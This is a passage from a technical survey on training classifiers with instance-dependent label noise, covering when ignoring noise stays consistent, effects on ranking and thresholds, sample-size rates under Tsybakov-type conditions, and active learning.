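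Real differences in taste can look like labelling mistakes in the data. Suppose 70% of annotators favour one answer by a score gap of 4, and the other 30% favour the other answer by the same gap because they care more about, say, brevity. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model and almost always picks the answer that is better by their own standard. Yet the answer the majority considers clearly worse wins 31% of the time. Whether those labels are wrong depends on whose standard defines the clean label.

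Testing the model requires some care because the scores are normally fitted to the same choices they are supposed to explain. The fit gives larger gaps to pairs on which people agree more, so agreement will rise with the fitted gap almost automatically. Independent quality ratings by experts would avoid this, although mistakes in the ratings would cause the same problem as in the headline study. Another check is whether the gaps add up, as the model requires. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both gaps are about 1, so the gap between A and C should be about 2 and people should prefer A to C about 88% of the time. A constant rate of inattention would make the observed preference fall short of the predicted one, and the shortfall would grow with the length of the chain.

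### When a model does the labelling

Developers also use language models as annotators and judges. If such a model always gives the same response to the same input, its flip probability at any input is either 0 or 1. In the running example, a model that switches classes at 0.1 instead of 0 gives 50 wrong labels per 1,000, all between those two points. These errors are even more concentrated than under the margin-dependent curve. Asking the model again will never reveal them, and a learner that fits the model's labels perfectly will learn the same wrong boundary.

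There is some evidence that neural networks and people find the same inputs hard, but it comes from image classifiers, not language models. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* compared classifiers of different accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found that the more accurate ones made their remaining mistakes on images with higher human uncertainty. *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* reports that networks and people confuse similar pairs of classes. If this carries over to text, replacing human annotators with a model would make the errors more consistent but leave them on much the same inputs, and a person's second opinion would be least reliable on the inputs where the model most needs correcting.

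## Proofs about training on the noisy labels as they are

The simplest way to deal with label noise is to train on the noisy labels as if they were correct. With enough data, a good learner then produces a classifier that predicts noisy labels about as well as possible. For many noise processes, though not all, that classifier is also the best one for clean labels. This holds for most margin-dependent noise, and the proofs are short. They also show which annotator errors will remain however much data the learner has.

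### Why the best classifier can stay the same

Suppose flips do not depend on the class, so that a single ρ(x) applies. The noisy class probability is then (1 − 2ρ(x))·η(x) + ρ(x), or in the form given earlier,

η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x))·(η(x) − ½).

If ρ(x) is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive, and η̄(x) lies on the same side of one half as η(x). The Bayes classifier depends only on that side, so it is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones. For example, if η(x) = 0.6 and ρ(x) = 0.45, the noisy class probability is 0.51, which still favors the positive class, though only weakly.

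Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, had proved a similar result for the case when some available classifier predicts the clean labels perfectly. Menon and colleagues removed that condition, so the clean labels may be uncertain. The argument does not use distance from the boundary, so the Bayes classifier would not change even if flips were most common far from the boundary.

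### From noisy excess error to clean excess error

With finite data a learner only gets close to the best classifier, so we need to know what "close" on noisy labels means for clean ones. Noise multiplies the cost of disagreeing with the Bayes classifier at x by 1 − 2ρ(x), so the clean cost there is the noisy cost divided by the same factor. If no flip probability exceeds ρ_max, averaging over all inputs gives the classification theorem of Menon and colleagues:

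clean excess error ≤ noisy excess error / (1 − 2ρ_max).

A method that is consistent on noisy labels, meaning its excess error on them goes to zero, is therefore also consistent on clean labels. The clean excess error is at most the noisy excess error times 1.25 at ρ_max = 0.1, 5 at 0.4 and 50 at 0.49. If a classifier is one percentage point worse than the best on noisy labels, it may be up to 5 points worse than the best on clean labels at ρ_max = 0.4. At 0.49 the bound is 50 points, which random guessing also meets when the clean labels are deterministic.

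Under uniform noise the bound is exact. Otherwise a classifier reaches it only if all its mistakes fall on the noisiest inputs. Margin-dependent noise comes close to this worst case, because a good classifier's remaining mistakes tend to lie near the boundary, where flips are most common. In the running example, the clean excess error is 2.7 times the noisy excess error for a classifier that switches at 0.1, and 21 times for one that switches at 0.01. Because ρ(x) reaches one half at the boundary, this ratio has no upper limit and the theorem gives no bound.

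Menon and colleagues offer another bound that is meant to depend less on the worst input. For any α between 0 and 1,

clean excess error ≤ (noisy excess error / (1 − 2ρ_max))^(1−α) · (E[1/(1 − 2ρ(x))])^α,

where E is the average over all inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs have a flip probability of 0.49 and the rest have none. The average of 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)) is then only 1.49, although its maximum is 50. They conclude that a small share of very noisy inputs does little harm.

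The conclusion is right, but this inequality does not prove it. Its right-hand side is a weighted geometric mean of the earlier bound and the average, so it lies between the two. Since the average is always at least 1, the new bound can be smaller than the old one only when both are at least 1, and such bounds are uninformative because an excess error can never exceed 1. In the example, when the noisy excess error is 1 point, the old bound is 50 points and the new one, with α = ½, is 86.

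Their simulation does not test the claim either. It has 16 equally likely inputs with η = 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 1. The flip probability is 0.49 at the eighth input and between 0.1 and 0.4 at the others, depending on the run. As the sample grew from 100 to 1,600, the clean excess error fell towards zero, and it fell faster when the other inputs had less noise. But η is 1/2 at the eighth input, so both predictions are equally good there and the high flip rate at that input cannot affect the excess error.

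A lemma from Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, does support the conclusion. They measure the "relative signal strength" at an input by the ratio of η̄(x) − ½ to η(x) − ½, or zero if the two have opposite signs. When flips do not depend on the class, this is simply 1 − 2ρ(x). For any κ > 0,

clean excess error ≤ Pr[signal strength ≤ κ] + noisy excess error / κ.

To get the bound, we assume the classifier gets every input with a weak signal wrong, and apply the usual conversion to the rest. In the example with 1% of very noisy inputs, we can take κ just below 1, which improves the guarantee from 50 points to 2.

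The lemma also applies to the running example, where setting κ = 0.03 makes the weak inputs a strip around the boundary that holds 0.3% of the distribution. If the noisy excess error is 0.01 points, the clean excess error is at most 0.64 points. Ignoring the noise is therefore consistent here even though the flip probability reaches one half, but the clean excess error may shrink much more slowly than the noisy one.

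Learners rarely minimise the number of errors directly, because this is computationally hard, so they minimise a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss. Menon and colleagues point out that the result still holds if the model is flexible enough. Such a model, trained with the logistic loss on noisy labels, will approach η̄(x), and thresholding η̄(x) at one half gives the Bayes classifier. However, the model's probabilities will be wrong as estimates of η(x). If an input's true label is certain to be positive but is flipped 30% of the time, the model will give it a probability of 0.7.

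### Putting inputs in the right order

Many systems use scores to rank inputs, for instance to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first. A common measure of ranking quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. For each cut-off, the curve plots the share of positives that score above it against the share of negatives that do. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking inputs by η(x) gives the highest possible AUROC.

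Noise can reverse that order without changing the Bayes classifier. Suppose one input has η = 0.9 and ρ = 0.4, and another has η = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1. Their noisy class probabilities are

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.58 and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.66.

In an example from Menon and colleagues, the flip probability is ρ(x) = η(x)/2, which makes η̄ = η·(3/2 − η). This peaks at η = 0.75, so an input with η = 0.95 has a lower η̄ than one with η = 0.6. Both values of η̄ are above one half, so a classifier that thresholds η̄ at one half gets both inputs right. But a learner that ranks by η̄ will put the less certain input first, and more data will not correct this.

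Boundary-consistent noise rules out both cases, because flips cannot become more likely as inputs move away from the boundary. When flips do not depend on the class, the identity for η̄ − ½ proves that the noise preserves the order of inputs by η. Where η > ½, moving to a higher η increases η − ½ and cannot reduce 1 − 2ρ, so their product increases. Where η < ½, the same argument applies with the signs reversed. Two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary keep their order because their noisy class probabilities stay on opposite sides of ½.

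Class-dependent flips are harder to handle, and this is where the model's third condition comes in. A calculation close to one in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* shows how it works when the functions are smooth. Let u(z) be the clean class probability at score z. Differentiating the formula for the noisy class probability gives its slope:

(1 − f₊ − f₋)·u′ + f₋′·(1 − u) − f₊′·u.

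The third condition says that f₊ − f₋ never increases, so f₊′ ≤ f₋′. Replacing f₊′ by f₋′ can only lower the expression, so the slope is at least

(1 − f₊ − f₋)·u′ + f₋′·(1 − 2u).

The last term is never negative, because f₋ does not decrease where u is below one half and does not increase where u is above it. The rest is the slope of u times a positive factor, so η̄ increases wherever η does.

The condition treats the two classes differently because, on the negative side of the boundary, false positives can raise an input past the boundary, while false negatives only move it further down. Suppose 40% of negative labels flip on the negative side, and no other labels flip. An input with η = 0.45 then gets η̄ = 0.67 and ranks above one with η = 0.6, whose labels are all correct. If 40% of positive labels flip there instead, the first input gets η̄ = 0.27 and the order is unchanged.

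Menon and colleagues turn this into a bound on the AUROC. Let π be the share of positive clean labels, π̄ the share of positive noisy labels, and ρ_max half the largest value of ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x). The ranking excess is the best possible AUROC minus the AUROC of the scores in question. Under boundary-consistent noise,

clean ranking excess ≤ [π̄(1 − π̄) / (π(1 − π))] · noisy ranking excess / (1 − 2ρ_max).

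The factor in square brackets makes noise more harmful when one class is rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are positive and uniform noise flips 20% of labels. Then 20.6% of the noisy labels are positive, nearly all of these are wrong, and the bracket equals 16.5. The full conversion factor is 27.5, so a shortfall of 0.01 in AUROC on noisy labels corresponds to 0.275 on clean ones. If the classes were equally common, the same shortfall under the same noise would correspond to 0.017.

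### Decisions at other thresholds

A threshold of one half is right when both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose that a clinic considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless recall. It should then recall every patient whose probability of disease is above 20%. For a general threshold t, and flips that do not depend on the class, the formula for η̄ gives

η(x) > t exactly when η̄(x) > t + ρ(x)·(1 − 2t).

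With t = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, the correct cut-off for the noisy class probability η̄ is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.38. A clinic that keeps the cut-off at 0.2 will recall everyone, because even a patient who is certainly healthy has η̄ = 0.3.

If the flip rate were the same for all patients and the clinic knew that rate, the clinic could use a cut-off of 0.38. When the rate varies, the correct cut-off varies too, from 0.2 where labels are reliable to almost 0.5 where they are nearly random. Boundary-consistent noise helps a little because it preserves the order of inputs, so a single cut-off still separates patients above 20% from those below. But that cut-off depends on the flip rates among patients near 20%, which the clinic would have to learn from another source, such as a small set of carefully checked labels.

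The same problem affects other measures of performance. Balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes, is often used when one class is rare. Its best threshold is the share of positives, which is usually not one half. Menon and colleagues note that class-conditional noise leaves the best classifier for balanced error unchanged, but instance-dependent noise in general does not. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) restricts its consistency result for balanced error to clean labels, because training on corrupted labels recovers η̄ rather than η.

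### Flips that move the boundary

When flips depend on the class, even a threshold of one half can fail. The clean class probability is above one half exactly when

η̄(x) > ½ + (ρ₋(x) − ρ₊(x))/2.

If the screening programme that misses a fifth of tumours never raises a false alarm, then ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0. A patient with η = 0.6 has η̄ = 0.48, so a learner that ignores the noise will predict "healthy". It will predict a tumour only where η is above 0.625.

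The damage is limited to uncertain cases. A patient who certainly has a tumour gets η̄ = 0.8, which is still above one half. Zhu and colleagues proved more generally that if the clean labels are deterministic, the noise leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged as long as ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) are both below one half at every input. But a guarantee that covers every possible clean distribution requires flip probabilities that do not depend on the class.

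According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, the weaker condition ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 ensures that the noisy label remains informative about the true one at every input. But a learner that ignores the noise can still misclassify inputs under this condition. With ρ₊ = 0.6 and ρ₋ = 0, an input that is certain to be positive has η̄ = 0.4, and one that is certain to be negative has η̄ = 0. These values are easy to tell apart, but a cut-off of one half puts both inputs in the negative class.

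Annotators can also agree on the wrong boundary. Suppose that in the running example they place the boundary at 0.1 instead of 0, and make random errors around it with probability ½·exp(−10|x − 0.1|). Between 0 and 0.1, the flip probability is then above one half, reaching 82% just to the right of 0. A learner with unlimited data will converge to a boundary at 0.1. Its noisy excess error will be zero, but measured against the clean labels, it will misclassify 5% of inputs.

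The share of wrong labels is a poor predictor of the learner's clean error. When the annotators' boundary moves, the share rises only from 5% to 6.8%, while the learner's eventual clean error rises from zero to 5%. Testing on held-out noisy labels favours the wrong classifier, because the true boundary has an error of 6.8% on such a test and the displaced boundary has 5%.

Suppose instead that annotators judge inputs by the true boundary at 0 but find those around 0.1 hardest, perhaps because the images there are blurriest. Then ρ(x) = ½·exp(−10|x − 0.1|), which is below one half everywhere except at 0.1. The noise no longer peaks at the true boundary, so it is not boundary-consistent. The learner still converges to 0, because most annotators are right everywhere except at 0.1.

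No training method can correct a displaced boundary without a further assumption or source of information. Both Zhu and colleagues and Im and Grigas (*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, 2023) report that, in the worst case, ignoring the noise is close to the best that any method can do with noisy labels alone.

### Limited models and limited data

The classification theorem compares a classifier with the best classifier of any kind, so it guarantees convergence only if the model can represent the Bayes classifier. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* notes that the best linear classifier for noisy labels may differ from the best one for clean labels. A small example shows how much they can differ.

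Suppose inputs on a line fall into three groups. The left group holds 45% of inputs, all positive, and 40% of its labels flip. The middle group holds 10%, all negative, and the right group holds 45%, all positive. Neither has any flips. The model must use a single cut, with one class on each side, or put everything in one class. Its two best options are:

| Rule | Clean error | Noisy error |
|---|---|---|
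| Everything is positive | 10% | 28% |
| Only the right group is positive | 45% | 27% |

A learner that ignores the noise will choose the rule with 45% clean error. Because of the flips, misclassifying the left group adds little to the error measured on the noisy labels, so the learner gets that group wrong to get the middle one right. A model that could make two cuts would avoid this tradeoff and classify every input correctly.

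Ghosh and colleagues bound the damage for any class of models. Let ε be the lowest clean error in the class. A classifier's noisy error is the average flip rate plus a weighted error, in which a mistake at x counts with weight 1 − 2ρ(x). For the best clean classifier, the weighted error is at most ε, because no weight exceeds 1. The classifier that the learner chooses has a weighted error no larger than that. Since every weight is at least 1 − 2ρ_max,

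clean error of the learned classifier ≤ ε / (1 − 2ρ_max).

In the example, ε = 10% and ρ_max = 0.4, so the bound is 50%, not far above the actual 45%. If ε = 0, the learned classifier makes no errors either. The standard halfspace setting meets this condition because the true boundary is a hyperplane and the learner searches among hyperplanes.

When ε is above zero, the bound is weaker than the theorem of Menon and colleagues because it limits the error itself rather than the excess error. If natural ambiguity makes a clean error of 10% unavoidable, the bound allows an error of 50% at ρ_max = 0.4, even when the model class contains the Bayes classifier. Ghosh and colleagues suggest avoiding this by defining the clean label as the Bayes classifier's prediction. Natural ambiguity then counts as label noise, and ε is zero whenever the model class contains the Bayes classifier.

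The choice of loss also matters more for limited models. The bound holds for the error count and for any loss whose values for the two labels always add up to the same constant. The ramp and sigmoid losses have this property, but the convex losses used in support vector machines and logistic regression do not. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) had already shown that squared loss tolerates only uniform noise, and that the other alternatives to the error count examined there do not tolerate even that. Losses with the constant-sum property are hard to minimise. This is one reason for special algorithms such as the Isotron, which Menon and colleagues use for linear scores.

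All these results assume either unlimited data or a noisy excess error that is already small. For finite samples, Ghosh and colleagues offer only a plausibility argument that the error on the sample will be close to the error on the whole distribution if the model class is simple relative to the number of examples. Large neural networks can violate this condition by memorising individual wrong labels. When Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, from scratch on noisy CIFAR labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased.

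They then kept the noisy labels away from the part of the system that could memorise them. A pretrained vision model, DINOv2, turned each image into a list of features, and a linear classifier learned from those features and the noisy labels, with no correction for noise. Its accuracy was about 98.7% when trained on the human labels of CIFAR-10N, and 95.7% when trained on the "worst" label set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, so that 40% of labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100N it scored 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier method. The pretrained features probably account for much of that improvement, since they determine how accurate the classifier can be even without noise. But the small loss of accuracy on the worst labels fits the theory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the best classifiers for those labels and for clean ones disagree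 on no more than 4% of images.

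## How noise at the boundary changes the number of examples needed

With unlimited data, a learner that ignores margin-dependent noise usually finds the right boundary. The number of examples it needs depends more on how close the flip probability comes to one half near the boundary than on the share of wrong labels. In the running example, 5% of labels are wrong, but locating the boundary to within 0.01 takes about 400 times as many examples as it would under uniform 5% noise.

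### From the shape of the noise to an exponent

The Tsybakov condition limits the share of inputs whose labels are close to random:

Pr[ρ(x) ≥ ½ − t] ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)).

For margin-dependent noise, α follows from the shape of the flip function. Suppose the clean labels are deterministic, inputs are evenly spread, and the flip probability at a small distance d from the boundary is

ρ = ½ − c·d^k.

Then ρ is at least ½ − t exactly where c·d^k ≤ t, which means d ≤ (t/c)^(1/k). The share of inputs within a given distance is proportional to that distance, so the probability in the Tsybakov condition grows as t^(1/k). Setting α/(1−α) equal to 1/k gives

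α = 1/(1 + k).

A larger k means a flatter flip function, a wider band of nearly random labels and a smaller α. In the running example, ½·exp(−10|x|) is approximately ½ − 5|x| near zero, so k = 1 and α = ½. The logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model also has k = 1. Du and Cai's Gaussian curve is approximately ½ − ½(wᵀx)² near the boundary, so k = 2 and α = ⅓. Massart noise is the case k = 0, where the flip probability stays a fixed distance below one half and α = 1.

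In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak (2008) consider the linear case the most likely in practice. They argue that small errors in measuring the inputs smooth the class probability, so it usually crosses one half at a nonzero slope.

Natural ambiguity in the clean labels makes the problem harder. The noisy probability margin is the clean margin times 1 − 2ρ(x), so if the clean margin grows as d^j and ½ − ρ grows as d^k, the noisy margin grows as d^(j+k). When both are linear, the noisy margin is quadratic and the exponent for the noisy labels is α = ⅓ instead of ½.

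### How fast the error falls

Without any assumption about the noise, the noisy excess error of a good learner falls as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of examples. Four times as much data then halves it. Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth discrimination analysis*, showed that it can fall faster when few inputs have a class probability near one half. For classes of classifiers of limited complexity, the rate is

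noisy excess error ≈ n^(−1/(2−α)),

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

This formula is a limiting case of a theorem in Tsybakov (2004), *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*. The theorem gives n^(−κ/(2κ+r−1)), where κ = 1/α and r measures the complexity of the class, and this approaches the formula above as r goes to zero. For smooth boundaries, r is the number of input dimensions minus one, divided by the number of derivatives the boundary has. A boundary in the plane with two derivatives has r = ½, so with α = ½ the noisy excess error falls as n^(−4/7), slightly slower than the n^(−2/3) for a single threshold. Tsybakov also proved that no method can improve on this rate for all such problems, and that a learner can achieve it without knowing κ.

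Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, obtained the exponent 1/(2−α) for classes with a finite VC dimension V. V is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and for halfspaces it is the number of features plus one. For Massart noise with deterministic clean labels and h = 1 − 2ρ_max, their bound on the noisy excess error is of order V/(nh), times a logarithmic factor, once n exceeds V/h². With fewer examples, the bound is of order √(V/n), the same as with no assumption about the noise.

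Ten features give V = 11 and ρ_max = 0.49 gives h = 0.02, so the ceiling on the flip probability begins to help only at about 27,500 examples. Converting the bound to clean excess error divides it by h again, so the number of examples needed for a given clean error grows as 1/h². At ρ_max = 0.4 this is 25 times as many examples as with perfect labels, and at 0.49 it is 2,500 times as many.

| Flip probability near the boundary | α | Noisy excess error | Clean excess error |
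|---|---|---|---|
| Stays below ½ (k = 0) | 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−1) |
| Approaches ½ linearly (k = 1) | ½ | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/3) |
| Approaches ½ quadratically (k = 2) | ⅓ | n^(−3/5) | n^(−1/5) |
| Almost flat at ½ (k very large) | near 0 | close to n^(−1/2) | almost no improvement |

The last column applies to a threshold on a line with deterministic clean labels. The noisy excess error shows little of the slowdown, because its exponent never drops below one half. The exponent for the clean excess error is 1/(2k+1), or α/(2−α), which approaches zero as k grows. Reducing the clean error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data under Laplace noise and 100,000 times as much under Gaussian noise.

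All these rates assume that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest training errors, however much computing time that takes.

### A misplaced threshold in the running example

Suppose a learner has to choose between the true threshold at 0 and a wrong one at δ. The two rules disagree only on inputs between 0 and δ, which make up a share δ/2 of the distribution, so the wrong threshold has a clean error of δ/2. Its noisy excess error is

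½·∫₀^δ (1 − exp(−10x)) dx ≈ 2.5δ²,

compared with 0.45δ under uniform 5% noise. For δ = 0.01, that is 0.024 percentage points instead of 0.45.

Chance variation can easily hide such a small difference. Among 85,000 examples, about 425 lie between 0 and 0.01. On average, 223 of them have correct labels and 202 have wrong ones, so the true threshold makes 21 fewer errors on the training data than the wrong one. But the standard deviation of this difference is also 21, so the wrong threshold will often make fewer errors.

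The table gives the number of examples needed for the true threshold's average lead to reach one standard deviation, with at least one example expected to fall between the two thresholds.

| Noise | Wrong labels | Threshold off by 0.01 | Threshold off by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 200 | 2,000 |
| Uniform | 25% | 600 | 6,000 |
| Uniform | 40% | 4,800 | 48,000 |
| Margin-dependent | 5% | 85,000 | 80 million |

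A data set with 40% of its labels flipped at random is far better for locating the boundary than one with 5% flipped, mostly near the boundary. Massart and Nédélec make a related point about earlier bounds, which depended on the error rate of the Bayes classifier. That error rate is high under uniform 25% noise, but their own bound still falls almost as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, because each label is correct with probability 75%.

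The average lead is 2.5nδ², and its standard deviation is about √(nδ/2). They are equal when

δ ≈ 0.43·n^(−1/3).

The misplacement therefore shrinks as n^(−1/3) and the noisy excess error as n^(−2/3), which matches the general formula. Under uniform noise, both shrink as 1/n.

The learner actually compares all thresholds at once, which changes the constant but not the exponent. Kim and Pollard worked out this cube-root behaviour in 1990, and *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization* applies their theorem to thresholds. *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis to linear classifiers with several features, provided that the error rises quadratically around the best classifier, as it does with linear flip functions.

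### What knowing the noise curve is worth

A learner that counts errors chooses between two candidate thresholds using only the examples that lie between them. If it knows more about the noise, it can also learn from the examples outside that interval.

Suppose the learner knows that inputs are evenly spread from −1 to 1 and that the noise is symmetric around the boundary. Flips in the two directions cancel out, so the share of positive labels estimates the fraction of the interval to the right of the boundary. If 49% of labels are positive, the estimated threshold is about 0.02. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 1/√n, so 10,000 examples are enough for an accuracy of about 0.01.

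A learner that knows everything about the curve ½·exp(−10|x − θ|) except the threshold θ can do better by choosing the θ that makes the observed labels most likely. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.38/√n, which reaches 0.01 with about 1,400 examples. Not knowing the steepness makes little difference in a large sample, because in this symmetric example an error in the steepness does not shift the estimated threshold.

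*Optimal third root asymptotic bounds in the statistical estimation of thresholds* (2007) contrasts the convergence rates from minimizing a smooth loss and from minimizing the number of training errors. When the loss changes smoothly with the parameter, the estimate's error typically shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of examples. The number of training errors jumps each time the threshold passes an example, and near the best threshold each jump is almost as likely to be up as down.

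The faster rate is only useful if the assumptions are right. In the asymmetric version of the noise, with Du and Cai's factor λ = 0.3 on the positive side, the flip probability on that side is ½·exp(−3x). Positive labels then flip more often than negative ones, and only 44.6% of the noisy labels are positive. As a result, the counting method places the threshold at 0.108, and its clean error stays at 5.4% however much data it gets. The learner that minimises training errors still converges to the true threshold of 0, because the flip probability is below one half everywhere except at the boundary.

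A weaker assumption is that the noisy class probability η̄ changes smoothly. The learner can then estimate η̄ by averaging the labels of nearby inputs and put the boundary where the estimate crosses one half. In the running example, the slope of η̄ changes at a bounded rate, so standard results on local averaging give a misplacement of order n^(−2/5). This rate is between the n^(−1/3) of error counting and the n^(−1/2) of a fully specified curve.

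Mammen and Tsybakov had concluded that such "plug-in" methods could not guarantee fast rates. In *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) disproved two conjectures that grew out of this work, namely that plug-in classifiers generally converge more slowly than those that minimise training error and that no classifier can converge faster than 1/n.

### Choosing which inputs to label

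In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, based on the labels it has already seen. With perfect labels, this is a binary search. The learner repeatedly requests the label at the midpoint of the interval known to contain the boundary, and each label rules out half of that interval.

When labels are noisy, the learner has to search more cautiously. In the probabilistic bisection that Castro and Nowak describe, the learner starts with a uniform probability density for the position of the boundary and requests a label at its median. If class probabilities always differ from one half by at least b, the learner multiplies the density by 1 + 2b on the side where the label places the boundary and by 1 − 2b on the other, then requests a label at the new median. A wrong label shifts the search for a while but never rules out the true position.

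Under Massart noise, the error of a closely related algorithm falls exponentially with the number of labels, n. On an interval of length 1, the expected distance between the estimated and true boundaries is at most √2·exp(−nb²/2). With uniform 5% noise, b = 0.45, so this distance is below 0.00006 after 100 labels.

No such speed is possible when the flip probability approaches one half, because the search leads straight to the inputs with the least reliable labels. For k > 0, Castro and Nowak compare the best possible rates for the noisy excess error:

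- with randomly drawn inputs, n^(−(k+1)/(2k+1));
- with chosen inputs, n^(−(k+1)/(2k)), up to a logarithmic factor.

With k = 1 the rates are n^(−2/3) and n^(−1), and the misplacement shrinks as n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/2). As k grows, the advantage disappears.

The running example shows where the gain comes from. At distance 0.01, 45.2% of labels are wrong, so correct labels lead by 9.5 percentage points. If the learner could obtain independent labels at that distance, it would need about 110 for the average lead to equal one standard deviation. Earlier steps of the search add little to the total because labels farther out are more reliable. By contrast, when examples are drawn at random, only one in 200 falls between 0 and 0.01.

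| Method, under the margin-dependent noise of the running example | Labels for accuracy 0.01 | Labels for accuracy 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest training errors, random inputs | 85,000 | 80 million |
| Known noise curve, random inputs | 1,400 | 144,000 |
| Labels at a chosen distance | 110 | 10,000 |

These figures are for one-standard-deviation certainty, and the last row leaves out the labels used in the search, so a practical method would need several times as many.

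Castro and Nowak's algorithm for k > 0 divides its labels among three slightly offset grids of inputs, because a single grid might have a point almost exactly on the boundary, where labels are useless. It also has to be given the shape of the noise. *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Ramdas and Singh, 2015) removes this requirement with an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the algorithm labels inputs spread evenly over the current search interval, fits a threshold to them, and then narrows the search to an interval half as wide around that threshold. It achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, without being given k.

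Active learning depends more than passive learning on annotators making independent mistakes. If they all misplace the boundary at 0.1, active learning will converge to 0.1 faster than passive learning would. An active learner must also find inputs close to the boundary, which is easy on a line but may be hard in a collection of X-rays.

### Counting only the inputs where classifiers disagree

The Tsybakov condition counts nearly random labels wherever they are, so it can be far too pessimistic. Reversing the running example, so that ρ(x) = ½·exp(−10(1 − |x|)), moves the noise to the ends of the interval but leaves the condition's constants unchanged. The general formula still gives a rate of only n^(−2/3). But a threshold misplaced by δ now has a noisy excess error of at least 0.45δ, the same bound as under uniform 5% noise, and the learner will find the boundary as easily as in that case.

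Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, propose a condition that takes the available classifiers into account. For two classes, the model margin μ(h, x) of a classifier h is |2η̄(x) − 1| where h disagrees with the Bayes classifier and zero where they agree. Model Margin noise requires that, for every classifier h in the class and every t > 0,

Pr[0 < μ(h, x) ≤ t] ≤ B·t^(α/(1−α)).

Tsybakov noise implies this condition. An input counts towards the probability on the left only if its label is nearly random and h gets it wrong, so that probability is at most the share of inputs with nearly random labels.

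Mohri and Zhong prove that the reverse is false with a counterexample. They let x be uniform between 0 and 1 and set the class probability to ½ + c·x^β, with β large enough to violate the Tsybakov condition for a chosen α. The Bayes classifier then always predicts the positive class. Their hypothesis class contains only this classifier, which never disagrees with itself, so its model margin is zero everywhere and the new condition holds trivially.

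The example is logically sufficient but has little bearing on learning, since a learner with only one classifier to choose from needs no data. The distribution also satisfies the Tsybakov condition for a smaller exponent, α = 1/(1+β), so the condition fails only for the chosen α.

The reversed running example shows the benefit of the new condition better. If the class contains all thresholds between −0.5 and 0.5, every classifier in it agrees with the Bayes classifier at the noisy ends, and the model margin is at least 0.993 wherever they disagree. The new condition then holds for any α below 1, whereas the Tsybakov condition holds only up to ½. But if the class also includes thresholds near the ends of the interval, some of its classifiers disagree with the Bayes classifier on inputs whose labels are nearly random, and the new condition also holds only up to ½.

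An older margin condition, which Massart and Nédélec credit to Mammen and Tsybakov, handles both cases. It requires the noisy excess error of every classifier in the class to be at least (h·m)^(1/α), where m is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the Bayes classifier. In the reversed example this holds with α = 1 and h = 0.9 for all thresholds. Mohri and Zhong's key lemma derives an inequality of the same form from their own condition:

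m ≤ (B^(1−α)/α^α)·(noisy excess error)^α.

When clean labels are deterministic, m is the clean error. The lemma therefore gives a useful guarantee for the original running example, where the bound with the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) gives none. With α = ½ and B close to 0.1, a noisy excess error of 0.01 percentage points guarantees a clean error of at most 0.45 points. The lemma of Zhu and colleagues gives 0.64, and a similar inequality in Tsybakov's 2004 paper gives 0.63.

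Mohri and Zhong use the lemma to study learners that minimise a smoother loss instead of the number of errors. Suppose that at each input the excess error is at most the excess loss to the power 1/s. Then over the whole distribution, up to a constant,

noisy excess error ≤ (excess loss)^(1/(s−α(s−1))).

For the hinge loss used in support vector machines, s = 1 and the exponent is 1 whatever the noise. For the logistic loss, s = 2 and the exponent is 1/(2−α), which rises from ½ at α = 0 to 1 at α = 1. Ignoring constants, if the excess logistic loss is 0.0001, the bound on the noisy excess error is 0.01 at α = 0, about 0.002 at α = ½ and 0.0001 at α = 1.

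The exponent 1/(2−α) also appears in the sample-size rates, but here it converts one kind of error into another and does not determine how many examples a learner needs to reach a given excess loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) had already proved bounds with this exponent under the Tsybakov condition in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, so the new result weakens the assumption without improving the exponent.

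The class must also contain a Bayes classifier, and even then the bound may not go to zero. It measures excess loss relative to the lowest possible loss at each input separately, and the best classifier in the class may not reach that minimum. Linear logistic regression doesn't reach it on the running example, because no logistic curve exactly matches the noisy class probability. Some excess loss therefore remains however many examples there are, and the bound stays above zero, even though the fitted threshold converges to the true boundary by symmetry.

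## Efficient algorithms for linear boundaries, and hardness results

With one feature, a learner can find the classifier with the fewest training errors by trying every threshold, because 1,000 examples give only about 1,000 distinct choices. With ten features, hyperplanes can divide 1,000 examples into two classes in about 5 × 10²³ ways, which is too many to check one by one.

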